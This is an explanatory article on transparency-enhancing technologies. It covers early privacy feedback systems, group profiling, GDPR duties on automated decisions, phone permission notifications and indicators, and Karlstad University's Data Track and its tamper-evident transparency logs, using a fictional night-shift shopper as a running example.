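# Transparency-enhancing technologies: tools that show people how their data is collected and used in automated decisions

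## What transparency-enhancing technologies are and what the law requires

Transparency-enhancing technologies (TETs) are tools that show a person, or someone acting for them, what organisations do with data about them. Some are as simple as a notice on a phone that an app has just read its location. Others are web pages where a company lists what it has recorded about a customer, or programs that researchers use to test, from outside, how an advertising system chooses its audience. Computer scientists began to work out the idea in the early 1990s, when cameras and sensors were spreading through offices, and lawyers took it up in the 2000s as companies learned to predict people's behaviour from large databases. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to tell people what data they hold about them and, for some decisions that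 software makes alone, some of the logic behind the result.

### One person's data, from collection to decision

Marta, a fictional but ordinary shopper, works nights in a hospital laundry and shops on her phone during her break, around three in the morning. The shop's app records each page she opens and the time. Code that an advertising company supplied to the shop sends the same record to that company. Marta remembers typing in her address, but she does not see the rest of this collection stage, including the time stamps and the transfer to the advertising company.

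Aggregation comes next. A data broker, a firm that buys and combines records about people, links the visits with Marta's address, her supermarket loyalty card and the date she last moved house. Marta has never dealt with the broker and does not know its name, so she could not ask for her file.

Then a lender buys the file. Its software has analysed the records of several hundred thousand earlier customers and found that people who shop between midnight and 5 a.m. miss more payments than others, so it gives Marta a low score. The score is inferred data, meaning a conclusion that an organisation draws about a person rather than something she supplied or it observed. The pattern behind the score is a group profile, which the software found in many people's records and applies to anyone who fits. Marta can see neither the score nor the pattern. European law calls this kind of automated evaluation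 or prediction "profiling".

Finally, Marta tries to buy a washing machine in instalments, and the shop's site offers her only payment in full. This is an automated decision, because no person at the shop or the lender looked at her request. She may never learn that she was refused, and may simply think that the shop does not offer instalments. Her file contains no mistake for her to find, because she does shop at three in the morning. But the conclusion drawn from it is wrong in her case, since she shops at that hour because of her shifts and has never missed a payment.

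### From office cameras to profiles

*Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Bellotti and Sellen, 1993) gave one of the earliest accounts of what a transparency tool must do. It set out two principles that had emerged from the design of RAVE, a system used at EuroPARC, Rank Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge. RAVE put a camera, monitor, microphone and speaker in every office so that colleagues could look in on one another without leaving their desks. The first principle, control, means that people can decide what information they give out and who gets it. The second, feedback, means that people learn when a system captures information about them, what it captures and who receives it.

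In RAVE, a sound marked the beginning and end of each "glance", a one-way video view of a colleague lasting a few seconds, and the system could announce who was looking. Longer video calls rang first and showed the caller's name. In the common areas, where colleagues could leave a video view open indefinitely, a monitor beside the camera displayed what the camera saw. Bellotti and Sellen thought the monitor was inadequate because only people who already knew such systems would realize that the picture might be transmitted, and even they could not tell when or to whom. They also noticed that people who kept a permanent video link between two offices tended to forget it was there, particularly when the colleague at the other end had moved out of shot but could still see them.

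They then listed what a system should give people feedback about and control over: capture (what information it picks up), construction (what happens to the information inside it), accessibility (who can get the information) and purposes (what people want it for). The list roughly matches the stages of Marta's story. They wrote that purposes lie outside the system, so people may have to infer them from how others use the data, and that technical control over purposes is not feasible. This is still true, because a tool can log every access but can record the reason only if somebody supplies it.

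In 2002 *Privacy Mirrors*, by Nguyen and Mynatt, added the idea that a system should keep a history of who looks at people's information and show it to them. Its example was Augur, a shared calendar that their group at the Georgia Institute of Technology was building, which logged who looked at whose calendar, when, how often and from where. Colleagues would have to answer for visits they knew were visible, and the calendar's owner could change her settings or her habits. Because a busy person will not read a log, Nguyen and Mynatt proposed three levels of feedback: something to take in at a glance, a display to stop and read, and an interactive view for anyone with questions. Someone who does not care who reads her calendar should not get the information at all.

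Both systems relied on social pressure, because the people watching were colleagues, and a colleague who looked in too often could expect a remark about it. Marta lacks that protection because social pressure has no effect on a lender's scoring software.

By the mid-2000s the European Commission and companies such as Philips were investing heavily in "ambient intelligence", meaning homes, shops and streets full of sensors that would adapt to people without asking them anything. In 2008 the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued that these environments would depend on profiling, and she called for tools that would let people see and judge the profiles that might affect their lives. The same year Marit Hansen, of the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, defined such tools as those that give the individual "clear visibility of aspects relevant to" her data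 and her privacy, a definition later authors took up. Hedbom (2009), in *A Survey on Transparency Tools for Enhancing Privacy*, considered this too narrow because it left out people who act on the individual's behalf, such as data protection officers, so he added them. This matters in practice because Marta is unlikely to test a lender's software by herself, but a consumer group might.

### Hiding data and showing its use

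Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), by contrast, hide data or limit how much is disclosed. For example, a person might use a different pseudonym with each shop, or a digital certificate that proves she is over eighteen without revealing who she is. In *A Categorization of Transparency-Enhancing Technologies*, Zimmermann (2015) gave two reasons why PETs are not enough where companies profile people. Many users are willing to hand over data because they want the service or the personalisation, and a PET can hardly stop a company from getting data about the same person elsewhere or drawing inferences from the data it already has. A pseudonym would have hidden Marta's identity only until she had to give an address for the delivery of her washing machine.

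Transparency has the opposite weakness, because the organisation still holds the data. Hansen conceded that an invasive practice remains invasive when everyone can see it, and she thought that disclosing less data usually protects people better than notice followed by a choice. A transparency tool can even expose people further. Hedbom pointed out that anyone who impersonates the user can see whatever the tool displays, and that some tools require the organisation to keep extensive logs, which are themselves sensitive. Zimmermann noted that people had to identify themselves with their social security number to look up their profile on AboutTheData, a portal run by the American data broker Acxiom.

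### Why a person's own data are not enough

Hildebrandt's main argument is that a person's own data do not show her what companies infer from them. A company builds a group profile by searching many records, often other people's, for patterns, and then applies the profile to a person whose data match it. Her data determine whether she fits the profile, but not what the company concludes from the match. If the lender sent Marta a complete copy of her file, she could see and correct her address, her purchases and the time stamps. She would not find the rule that night-time shoppers are poor risks, because the rule describes a group rather than her in particular.

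The law of the time offered little help with this. The 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced, covered only data relating to an identifiable person. That included a credit score with Marta's name on it but not the profile that produced the score, which the company could also treat as a trade secret. FIDIS, an EU research network on identity and profiling, noted that when a company profiles groups, the link to any one person's data may be lost, and data protection law may then no longer apply.

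Hildebrandt gave an example, with invented figures, of what a company could do with such knowledge. One profile shows a 67% chance that a person is a smoker on the verge of quitting. Another shows an 80% chance that she will keep smoking if she gets free cigarettes with her groceries and news items linking smoking to less dementia. She sees the cigarettes and the news items, and may well believe that the decision to keep smoking was her own. In 2007, the FIDIS network described a more everyday case, in which a coffee machine refuses caffeine to a customer with shaking hands because it classes her as overagitated, when the cause is a genetic disorder. In the network's view, the customer should be able to press a button, check why the machine refused, and file a complaint. Neither the law nor the technology of the time provided for anything close to this.

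Two types of tool follow from this. Zimmermann credits the distinction to Hildebrandt, and Hedbom quotes it from a FIDIS report. In type A, the organisation that holds the data gives the person access to its processing, through a legal right or through software. Type B is counter-profiling, in which the person or someone acting for her watches how the system behaves and guesses which group profiles she matches and what they mean for her. Marta could try type B by applying again at noon, or by asking a friend with a similar income and a daytime job to apply for the same machine.

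What people learn through access depends on the honesty and thoroughness of the data holder, and FIDIS thought it nearly impossible for citizens to check whether organisations met even their existing duties. Counter-profiling relies on guesswork. FIDIS warned that a tool that tried to anticipate undisclosed profiling would have to collect and analyse all kinds of data in all kinds of ways, and would probably produce a vast number of different profiles for one person. Hansen declined to build her definition around counter-profiling for much the same reason, adding that the estimates would be least reliable where a company refuses to disclose anything, which is where people need them most. This is a strong objection to a program meant to predict every profile that might apply to a person, but a weaker one to a narrow experiment that changes one detail of an application and looks for a change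 in the result.

Hildebrandt also did not expect access to succeed if it came as pages of text. She wanted people to be able to play with a system and get a feel for how their behaviour triggered it, with the technical detail available to anyone who wished to go to court. She recognised that some profiling might become too complex for even its designers to explain. *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (Delacroix and Veale, 2019) argues that profiling may also undermine people's capacity for ethical agency, which requires a gap between the self a person presents and the self she conceals. On that view, profiling could weaken Marta's ethical agency even if she knew her full profile.

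### How the tools differ

Tools of the same type can work very differently for the user, and Zimmermann describes them by several further properties. Some tools inform people before an organisation collects data (ex ante), some during collection (in real time) and some afterwards (ex post). Tools also differ in who runs them, which can be the organisation that holds the data, the person herself on her own device, or a third party. Some combine these. Data Track, a personal log of what someone has disclosed to whom, runs partly on the person's system and partly on the organisation's. Push tools alert people automatically, while pull tools show information only when someone consults them. Read-only tools only display information, while interactive tools also let people delete or change entries or restrict further collection.

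Zimmermann also asked which data a tool shows. Volunteered data are those a person knowingly discloses, like Marta's address. Observed data result from her use of a service, like her time stamps. Incidental data come from other people, as when a friend uploads an address book that includes Marta. Derived data, also called inferred data, are the product of analysis, like her score. An organisation can give a full account of volunteered and observed data while leaving out the derived data that a decision depends on.

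He tried the scheme on four tools of the time. Privacy Bird, a browser add-on, compared a website's privacy policy with the user's preferences. Lightbeam, another add-on, showed which companies were tracking the user across the web. The other two were Google's account page and the part of Amazon's book recommendation system where customers could see and edit the data behind their recommendations.

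| Tool | When it informs | Who runs it | Push or pull | What it shows | What the user can do | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Bird | Before | User and website jointly | Push | Privacy policy | Read only | Yes, by hand |
| Lightbeam | During and after | User | Pull | Observed data | Limit collection | Yes, by hand |
| Google My Account | During and after | Google | Pull | Volunteered, observed and derived data | Change, delete, limit collection | No |
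| Amazon book recommendations | During and after | Amazon | Pull | Volunteered, observed and derived data | Change, delete | Only in part |

Zimmermann gave the last column the most weight. Google's page showed people more kinds of data than Lightbeam and let them do more, yet he classed it as an "assertion" tool because neither users nor an auditor acting for them could check whether the information was correct and complete. He did not divide that category further because, in his view, no other feature makes up for the lack of a check. This may be a little severe, since people can learn something useful from an incomplete list, but they cannot conclude from it that a company does not hold a given item, which is often what they most want to know.

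### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, but largely leaves open how to meet them. It does not require anyone to build a transparency tool, and a letter can be enough.

Article 13 requires an organisation that collects data from a person to give her notice at that moment. It must tell her who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. Article 14 covers organisations that got the data from somewhere else, like the broker and the lender in Marta's case. They must also state the kinds of data and the source, and must normally give notice within a month. One of the exceptions covers cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and a broker with millions of files has an interest in reading it broadly.

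Article 15, the right of access, applies only when a person asks. She can require the organisation to confirm whether it uses data about her, give her a copy, and state the purposes, recipients, source and planned storage period. The organisation generally has a month to answer, can take two more if requests are complex or numerous, and may not normally charge. Any score the organisation has given her is data about her, so the copy should include it. The copy must not harm the rights of others. Under the regulation's preamble, those rights include trade secrets, but protecting them does not justify withholding everything.

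Articles 13, 14 and 15 all contain the same passage on automated decisions. An organisation that makes a decision covered by Article 22 must say so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences for the person. This is the closest these articles come to covering Hildebrandt's group profile. Lawyers long disputed how much an organisation has to reveal under this wording, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in 2025 in a case about a refused phone contract.

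Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically, much like what happened to Marta. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

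Hildebrandt found several gaps in the 1995 directive's version of this article, and some of them remain. The exceptions for contracts and laws were wide, and the present article keeps them and adds one for consent. The old rule did not apply if a human routinely signed off the software's proposal. That can still happen, though regulators insist that the human involvement be real. It was also unclear whether the article forbade anything unless the person invoked it. Regulators and the Court of Justice now treat Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to claim it. The last gap Hildebrandt listed matters most for Marta, because people cannot use a right against a decision they do not know about. The lender should have told her about the automated decision in its notice, and quite possibly did, deep in a privacy policy.

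Tools can help with each of these duties. In *Accomplishing Transparency within the General Data Protection Regulation*, Spagnuelo, Ferreira and Lenzini reviewed which existing tools could help organisations meet the regulation's requirements. They expected some resistance, since compliance can mean significant changes to a system's architecture.

### What to ask of each tool

Tools as different as a phone notice and a government register are hard to compare unless we ask the same questions about each. The first is which stage the tool shows: collection, aggregation, inference or decision. Seeing clearly what data is collected is useful, but it would not have helped Marta with the washing machine. The second is who runs the tool, and whether that party loses anything if the user learns more. The third is whether the user, or anyone else, can check that what the tool shows is correct and complete.

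Designers, including Nguyen and Mynatt, have tended to assume that people who understand a system will go on to change something, but only studies of actual users can show whether they do. Tools also differ in which legal duty they serve: notice under Articles 13 and 14, an answer under Article 15, or the safeguards of Article 22. Some serve no legal duty, and the organisation that runs such a tool can usually withdraw it whenever it likes.

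## Phone messages that report data collection as it happens

An app has to ask the operating system for access to a phone's location, contacts or microphone, and the operating system can log every request and show the log to the phone's owner. In 2013, Google's Android did some of this through a hidden screen called AppOps, where people could block an app's access to a particular kind of data and keep using the app. People needed a separate app to open the screen, and Google removed access to it that December in Android 4.4.2.

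Some phones had still not received that update by the summer of 2014, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could run a field study. They tested whether such a screen is enough or whether people also need a message about what their apps are collecting. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave 23 people the screen first and added the messages a week later.

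### What the phone counted and what the message said

For each app and each kind of data, the AppOps log held only the time of the latest access attempt and the length of any access still going on. The researchers' program copied this log every five minutes and counted accesses from the copies. If an app read the location several times between copies, the log would show only the last read, so the totals were probably too low.

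The best-known message read "Your location has been shared 5,398 times" and named Facebook, Groupon, GO Launcher EX and seven other apps. It covered the last 14 days, so the average was about sixteen times an hour. "Shared" was imprecise, because the log recorded that an app had read the location but could not show whether the app had then sent it to anyone.

Every message gave a total for one kind of data over a stated period and named three apps that had read it. The program picked the three at random, because a list of only the obvious ones, such as maps, would not have surprised people. The message filled the screen and offered three buttons. "Let me change my settings", which the researchers highlighted, opened AppOps. "Show me more before I make changes" opened a list of all the apps involved, with the most frequent at the top. "Keep sharing my location" closed the message. The buttons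 saved people from having to look for the settings later. This may matter because, in an earlier experiment the paper cites, a delay of 15 seconds between a clear privacy notice and the choice it concerned could cancel the notice's effect.

### What 23 people did

The participants were between 18 and 44 years old, with a median age of 23, and had an average of 89 apps each. They used their own phones for 22 days. For the first seven days, the program only recorded what the apps did. On the eighth day, the researchers sent everyone an email and a text message announcing AppOps, then gave them a week to use it on their own. For the last eight days, participants received one message a day at a random time between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. The messages covered location, contacts, calendar and call logs in random order, then covered all four again.

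| | AppOps only (7 days) | AppOps and daily messages (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed their permissions | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Number of reviews | 51 | 69 |
| People who restricted an app | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |
| Apps affected | 76 | 47 |

Participants made more than two thirds of all their restrictions before anyone had seen a count. They switched off apps they never used, features they did not need, and apps with no obvious reason to collect the data. The permission manager therefore led to many restrictions without the counts, with some help from the announcement, which the researchers describe as a weak nudge. But interest faded quickly, and the share of participants who opened AppOps fell from 39% on the third day of that week to 4% on the seventh.

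The daily messages prompted people to review their app permissions again. Of the 69 reviews in the last phase, 53 followed a message, as did 95 of the 122 restrictions. The researchers attributed a restriction to a message only if the person had tapped "Let me change my settings" and made the change within ten minutes. Five people who had made no restrictions during the first week with AppOps now made some, and eleven who had already restricted some apps added more restrictions. In the same phase, three people restored a permission because something had stopped working, including one who could no longer copy and paste in Facebook.

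The study had no comparison group that kept AppOps for a second week without messages, so it is unclear how many of the 95 restrictions people would have made anyway. It was probably not many, since few people were still opening the screen. The messages may also be more effective than they looked, because they came after everyone had already had a week to deal with the apps that bothered them most.

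Participants received 125 messages. They opened the settings from 53, chose to keep sharing in 31 cases and ignored 41. Only 17 messages led to a restriction, but these led to more than five restrictions each on average, and two thirds of the restrictions concerned a different kind of data from the one in the message. AppOps listed all of an app's permissions together, so someone who opened it after a message about location could see that the same app was reading her contacts. The messages seem to have worked mainly by getting people to open the settings.

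All eight participants who gave interviews said that the number in the message had caught their attention. One, whose message gave a total of 4,182, said "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone", and removed a weather app that he found had read his location thousands of times. Other participants never read the number. One was always at work when the messages came. Another was out running when a message covered his running app, and he dismissed it before he understood what it was.

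### When the message comes again

People opened the settings from 23 of 41 first messages but from only 11 of 41 second messages about the same kind of data. Almuhimedi and colleagues think that preferences are unlikely to change within four days, so people had little left to decide. The size of the numbers may also have contributed to the drop. The first message gave a total for at least two weeks and the second for only four days, so the second number was usually smaller, and the study found that people were more likely to open the settings when the number was high. The study therefore can't show how much of the drop came from people starting to ignore the messages.

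They leave open whether the messages would keep working beyond eight days, and other research gives some reason for doubt. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most quantitative studies have found that people dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than one would want. Some researchers attribute this to habituation, meaning that people respond less to something they see often. Others think that people misunderstand the warning or the system behind it. A clearer message would help with misunderstanding but would do little for somebody who no longer reads it.

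The 2014 study shows that a personal count, delivered with a way to act on it, can get young volunteers to change settings on their own phones. Its 23 participants are too few to estimate a rate for phone owners in general, and because they signed up for the study, they may care more about privacy than most people. The study also doesn't show whether they kept the restrictions after it ended.

### What reached ordinary phones

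Apple's iOS 8, released in 2014, already asked people occasionally whether they wanted to keep letting an app read their location in the background. Almuhimedi and colleagues saw this as a similar privacy nudge. In 2020 Apple added a coloured dot at the top of the screen that lights up while an app is using the camera or microphone. Android added a similar indicator in version 12, released in late 2021, along with a privacy dashboard. The dot doesn't interrupt people, show how many times an app has collected data, or offer a choice.

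Most people also fail to notice the dot. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, had 122 Android users carry out four tasks in imitations of well-known apps. In two of the tasks the app secretly used the camera or microphone, for example by switching the microphone on while the participant looked for a song. With the dot showing, 5% noticed, even though the researchers had shown everyone how the dot worked and asked after each task whether the app had used the camera or microphone. On the last task, after participants had answered that question three times, 2 of 57 noticed. The imitations ran in a web browser, which may have made the dot easier to miss than on a real phone, but most participants still missed it when they then looked at screenshots that included it. A larger indicator with more information did significantly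 better with a second group of 38 people.

Eye tracking also suggests that the standard indicator draws little attention. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (2024), Guerra, Milanese and colleagues showed it for eight seconds to 29 students while they did a quiz or played a game. On average, the students looked at it for about one second during the quiz and for no measurable time during the game. A pulsing disk held their gaze for about two seconds in the quiz and a fifth of a second in the game. The follow-up study, *Seeing is Believing* (2026), tested a pop-up with text and movement at the top centre of the screen, which drew considerably more attention. This design is closer to the full-screen message of 2014, so it is presumably more annoying too.

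People can also notice a message without understanding it. Johnson and colleagues gave seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities everyday tasks on a phone and a computer, during which security and privacy notifications appeared. The participants interpreted unfamiliar terms using everyday concepts. When they were unsure what a choice would do, some hesitated or avoided it, while others tried things out or asked for help.

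iPhone owners can get a fuller account from the App Privacy Report, which Apple introduced with iOS 15.2. It lists when each app read the location, contacts, photos, camera or microphone over the past seven days, and which internet domains the app contacted. It is off by default. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Big Step Forward?*, brought together twelve iPhone users at a Chinese university, most of whom said they were concerned about privacy. None had heard of the report, though one had it switched on without knowing. After trying it, all twelve said they would use it in future, but stated intentions are weak evidence of later use. According to *PrivacyAssist* (2026), which tested a warning tool for Android, 44% of participants were concerned about the collection of sensitive data, but only 19% regularly checked app permissions.

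The twelve iPhone users complained that the domain names meant nothing to them and that the report showed that an app had read their location, but not why. Wang and colleagues give the example of a weather app that read the location once to update the forecast and once while requesting advertisements. Apple's report would show both as the same kind of entry. Wang and colleagues built a tool that guesses the purpose by giving a language model the names of the functions in the app that asked for the data, the app's store description and its privacy policy. The tool therefore depends on material that the app's developer wrote.

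Google is extending Android's indicators. In December 2025, a test version for its Pixel phones added a blue location icon that people can tap to see which app is responsible, which the earlier alert did not show (Android Authority, 2025). In 2026 Google announced the indicator for Android 17. It appears when a "non-system app" reads the location, so system software does not trigger it. Google, which runs the indicator, also supplies much of that software. In August 2026, another test version added a page for AI agents that can read information or act inside apps, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026). The page was still empty, and Google has promised a status indicator for active agents later in the year.

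### An object that lights up when it blocks a tracker

All of these tools take up space on a screen that people are using for something else. *Privacy Care* (Mehta, Gooch and colleagues, 2021) proposed moving the information into physical objects that people can notice at the edge of their vision. One imagined example is a picture on the living-room wall that tilts further as the risk of unwanted access to the owner's devices grows.

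Shalawadi, Hvítklett and colleagues (2026), in *DataCrumb*, built a similar device for web tracking and placed it in three student homes for three days each. It is a cookie-shaped box containing a small computer. Phones and laptops have to look up a server's address before they can contact it. The box handles these lookups for the whole home network and refuses those for known tracking domains. When it refuses one, a buzzer sounds and a light comes on for 20 seconds under the logo of the company that owns the domain, such as Google or TikTok. A small screen shows running counts of all requests and blocked requests.

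The three students had thought of themselves as careful, since they rejected cookies or used a browser that blocks trackers. The box went off eight to fifteen times a day, often when they were not using a device, and this unsettled them. One began to wonder whether she had missed a cookie banner. Another said of his devices that "even when they're not doing anything, they're still talking to someone". They learned which companies' lights came on most.

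They also got tired of the box. "You feel like you've done your part, but then it keeps lighting up," one said. The buzzer was what they noticed most and liked least, which casts doubt on the idea that such objects can stay calmly at the edge of attention. One student put his phone away earlier in the evening, mainly to stop the beeping. Others admitted that they sometimes accepted all cookies just to get rid of the banner. None of them unplugged the box, but they had it for only three days and knew the researchers were coming back.

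The signals were also easy to misread. The lights and the buzzer marked requests that the box had blocked, and the researchers deliberately did not explain exactly what each signal meant. A student who took a light as proof that TikTok was collecting his data at that moment was seeing a blocked request, though he would have been right that his own precautions had not prevented the attempt. The box could not show what data the request would have carried, because an address lookup does not contain it.

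### What a count of accesses leaves out

Wang and colleagues found that Apple's report omits the purpose of data collection, which they point out Article 13 of the GDPR requires organisations to state. That duty falls on the company behind the app, and Apple and Google don't fulfil it by showing an indicator dot. The phone can record what leaves its sensors, but not what the company does with the data afterwards, how long it keeps them or whom it sells them to.

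None of these tools would have shown Marta, the night-shift worker who could not buy her washing machine in instalments, the step that mattered. The shop's app detected when she was shopping from her use of the app, which needed no permission, so no dot would have lit up. DataCrumb might have caught the transfer to the advertising company if she had been at home, but she was on her break at the hospital. The broker combined her records and the lender scored them on their own computers, which these tools do not monitor.

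How often an app reads a user's location is a poor guide to the consequences. A weather app may read it four thousand times and use it only to show the forecast. A single reading from a hospital at three in the morning could lead a company to conclude that the user is ill. And if a user's credit score depends on when they visit a shop, refusing the shop's app their location would not change the score.

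## Data Track: a personal record of what was disclosed to whom

Data Track, built by computer scientists at Karlstad University in Sweden, records what personal data a user gives to each organisation and what the organisation promised at the time. A phone can log that an app read its location, but it doesn't record this information. Users can search their records, compare them with the organisation's own file and use them to ask for corrections. Three EU-funded research projects, PRIME, PrimeLife and A4Cloud, paid for successive versions between the mid-2000s and 2016.

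### A receipt for each disclosure

The first version, from PRIME, needed compatible software on the user's computer and at the service. The user's software released data only after the service had stated who it was and why it wanted them. Once the user went ahead, Data Track stored what she had sent, the date, the recipient, the purpose and the full privacy policy that both sides had accepted.

FIDIS's *'Data Track' for Increasing Transparency for End Users* explains that the program kept its own copy of the policy because a company can replace the one on its website. Without that copy, a customer who returns after a dispute cannot tell whether she is reading the version she agreed to. The record could also hold special terms, such as a promise to delete her address after six months. Users could group records under a label like "Holiday 2006" and add notes about later phone calls.

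Each transaction also had its own number, which the user's program and the service both kept. *How can Cloud Users be Supported in Deciding on, Tracking and Controlling* (Fischer-Hübner, Angulo and Pulls, 2014) describes it as a random 16-byte number. That allows 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so nobody could realistically guess one. A user who presented the number could see the data from that transaction, so someone who had ordered under a pseudonym could check her data without revealing her name. But anyone who copied the number could presumably see the data too.

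In early tests, people did not understand what the program was doing when they sorted records by category or typed into a plain search box. The PRIME team instead tried unfinished questions, such as "Who has received my", followed by a menu of data types. It also tried a timeline of small pages that people could leaf through.

One tester saw little point in the record, "because you cannot undo it". The 1995 directive already let Europeans have data corrected or deleted in some circumstances, but many testers did not know that. The designers added buttons for requesting a correction or deletion. They also planned a function that would fill in an access request from the stored record and, if the company gave no answer or an incomplete one, draft a complaint to the data protection authority.

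### Comparing the user's copy with the company's

PrimeLife added online access, so that the user could compare the service's file with her own record. She could see whether the company had changed or deleted anything, or had added data such as a shop's rating of how far it trusts a customer. Marta needed to see this kind of added score. But she never sent anything to the broker or the lender, so her Data Track would hold no record of either company and no number for opening its file.

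A4Cloud, a project on accountability in cloud computing, replaced PrimeLife's tables with a picture called the trace view. Icons for items of data, such as an address or a card number, are along the top, icons for online services are along the bottom, and the user is in the middle. If she clicks on a service, lines run to everything she has sent it, and if she clicks on her address, lines run to every service that has it. A cloud icon next to a service opens a window showing the service's own copy of her data, including anything it has derived about her. From there she can ask the service to correct or delete an item.

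The Karlstad group tested this design in three rounds, with 13 to 16 people in each. In one test, Fischer-Hübner, Angulo and Pulls recruited 14 people aged 19 to 40, most of them experienced with computers. The participants pretended to buy a book online with a made-up credit card number, then used a mock-up of the trace view to answer questions about where their data had gone. All 14 could find out what they had sent to a particular company, and 13 found it easy to see which companies had a particular item. But only eight understood that they controlled the items in the top row, and participants had trouble understanding that they could also see the company's copy.

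The confusion persisted as the design changed. Fischer-Hübner (2015), in *Vertrauenswürdigkeit durch Transparenz* ("Trustworthiness through transparency"), reported where 17 testers thought Data Track kept its records. Four correctly said on their own computer. Nine thought the program stored them online, three thought the companies had them, and one said they were somewhere on the internet. Someone who makes this mistake may delete a record from her own computer and believe that a shop has deleted her address as well.

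Otherwise people liked the tool. In the same test, 15 of the 17 said they would use it at least a few times a month, though they had only tried it briefly in a laboratory. Testers of earlier designs were surprised and uncomfortable to learn that companies infer things like music tastes and shopping habits from the data people give them. In workshops on notifications, participants cared most about being told if a hacker had obtained their data, and least about being told if it had moved to another country.

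### Logs that a company cannot quietly rewrite

Data Track could show what a company had promised to do with data, but not what it did afterwards. Pulls (2015) writes in *Preserving Privacy in Transparency Logging* that "You cannot hold a controller accountable for what is unknown." The Karlstad group therefore designed transparency logs to go with the tool. Whenever a service uses someone's data, its software writes a short description of that use to a log. The user's program later collects the entries about her so she can compare them with the policy she accepted.

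*Insynd*, by Peeters and Pulls, gives the example of a hospital that logs every time someone opens or changes a patient's record. A patient who finds that somebody has been prying can complain to the hospital's ombudsperson. Swedish law already requires health care providers to tell patients, on request, who has seen their records, and Estonia shows people similar logs for government databases.

The entries may become evidence against the organisation that writes them, so the design must make any later change detectable. Outsiders must also be unable to read them, because even an entry stating that a psychiatrist opened a file is sensitive. Encrypting the text is not enough, because someone who could see that forty entries belonged to one patient would still learn how often she dealt with the hospital.

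Peeters and Pulls's scheme, Insynd, hides the connection between entries with a chain of keys. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. When the patient registers, the hospital sends her a secret first key, k<sub>0</sub>. Each entry uses one key, and the next key is the hash of the one before:

k<sub>i</sub> = Hash(k<sub>i−1</sub>)

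For each entry, the hospital uses the current key to compute a random-looking label and encrypts the description for the patient. It then overwrites the key with the next one. The patient has k<sub>0</sub>, so she can compute the same labels and fetch her entries. An intruder who stole the hospital's current key could compute the labels of her future entries but not her old ones, because the chain of keys cannot be run backwards. The log can sit on a cloud server that neither the hospital nor the patient has to trust, as long as patients connect through an anonymity network such as Tor. Otherwise its operator might link patients to the entries they collect.

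To expose tampering, the hospital signs a short fingerprint of the whole log whenever it adds entries, and links each fingerprint to the previous one. If anyone changes or removes an old entry, the log no longer matches the signed fingerprints. A patient can also prove to an outsider what a single entry contained without revealing the keys to the rest.

The scheme prevents a company from rewriting its account after a complaint, but it doesn't guarantee that the entries are true or complete. The hospital's own software writes them, and Peeters and Pulls accept that some trust in that software is inevitable. If Marta's shop sold her file without logging the sale, no cryptography would reveal it.

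The number of entries is another problem. SPECIAL (2019), a later EU research project on privacy, expected that the amount of information about data processing, and how often it is updated, would overwhelm most people. Logs also let hospitals monitor how their staff work, a problem that Fischer-Hübner, Angulo and Pulls did not address in their design.

### Reading a Google export at home

At the end of A4Cloud, the Karlstad group made a version of Data Track that needed no special software at the service. It could read one part of the data that Google lets users download through its Takeout page, the location history. The program ran on the user's own computer and showed her movements on a map, along with activities Google had inferred from her phone's location. Karlstad University's *Data Track*, the program's download page, states that the program sends no data over the network. The program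 encrypts what it reads with a new key at each launch, and destroys the data and the key when the user closes it.

The group gave this version to 16 people, and several thought the map was connected to Google's servers and would stay synchronised with them. They had downloaded the file to their own computers but did not realise they were looking at a separate copy, so they did not see why the program deleted the file at the end.

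Karegar, Pulls and Fischer-Hübner (2016), in *Visualizing Exports of Personal Data by Exercising the Right of Data Portability*, asked whether people were ready for exports like this. Participants had little interest in the activities Google had derived from their locations. They were more curious about their use of different services, such as how often they logged in to Facebook and how much time they spent there each day. They also worried about the security of the downloaded files.

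The study also covered data portability, the GDPR right to take one's data from one service to another. Most participants wanted to download and edit their data before giving it to a new service, and would have welcomed a tool like Data Track for this. In 2017, the university said that a future version would let them do so. But in *Data Track with Data Portability* (2016), Karegar reports that people did not clearly understand portability and could not think of when they would need it. Portability would not have helped Marta much either, because it covers only the data a person has provided, not what a company has inferred from it.

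### Why Data Track stayed a prototype

Karlstad University still describes the program as a proof of concept. Fischer-Hübner said in 2015 that the full version depended on cooperation from service providers. A shop would have had to install compatible software, accept the transaction numbers and open its files to customers whose names it might not know. Because hardly any shops supported Data Track, people had little reason to use it, and the lack of users gave shops little reason to support it.

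Since the GDPR does not require companies to support such tools, users have to rely on whatever exports the companies offer. Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) followed online services over time and found that services with many third-party trackers were less ready to export data. Users also have particular reason to ask about these services.

After a few years, a complete Data Track would list every shop, clinic and website its owner had dealt with and what she had told each of them. Participants in an A4Cloud workshop pointed out that it could become a single point of failure. In *Privacy-Friendly Cloud Storage for the Data Track*, Pulls proposed storing the records anonymously in the cloud. Because a phone or laptop might be compromised, small programs on the user's devices would add new records and a separate viewer would read them. The version for Google exports avoided this risk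 by deleting everything, but gave up the lasting record the project had set out to create.

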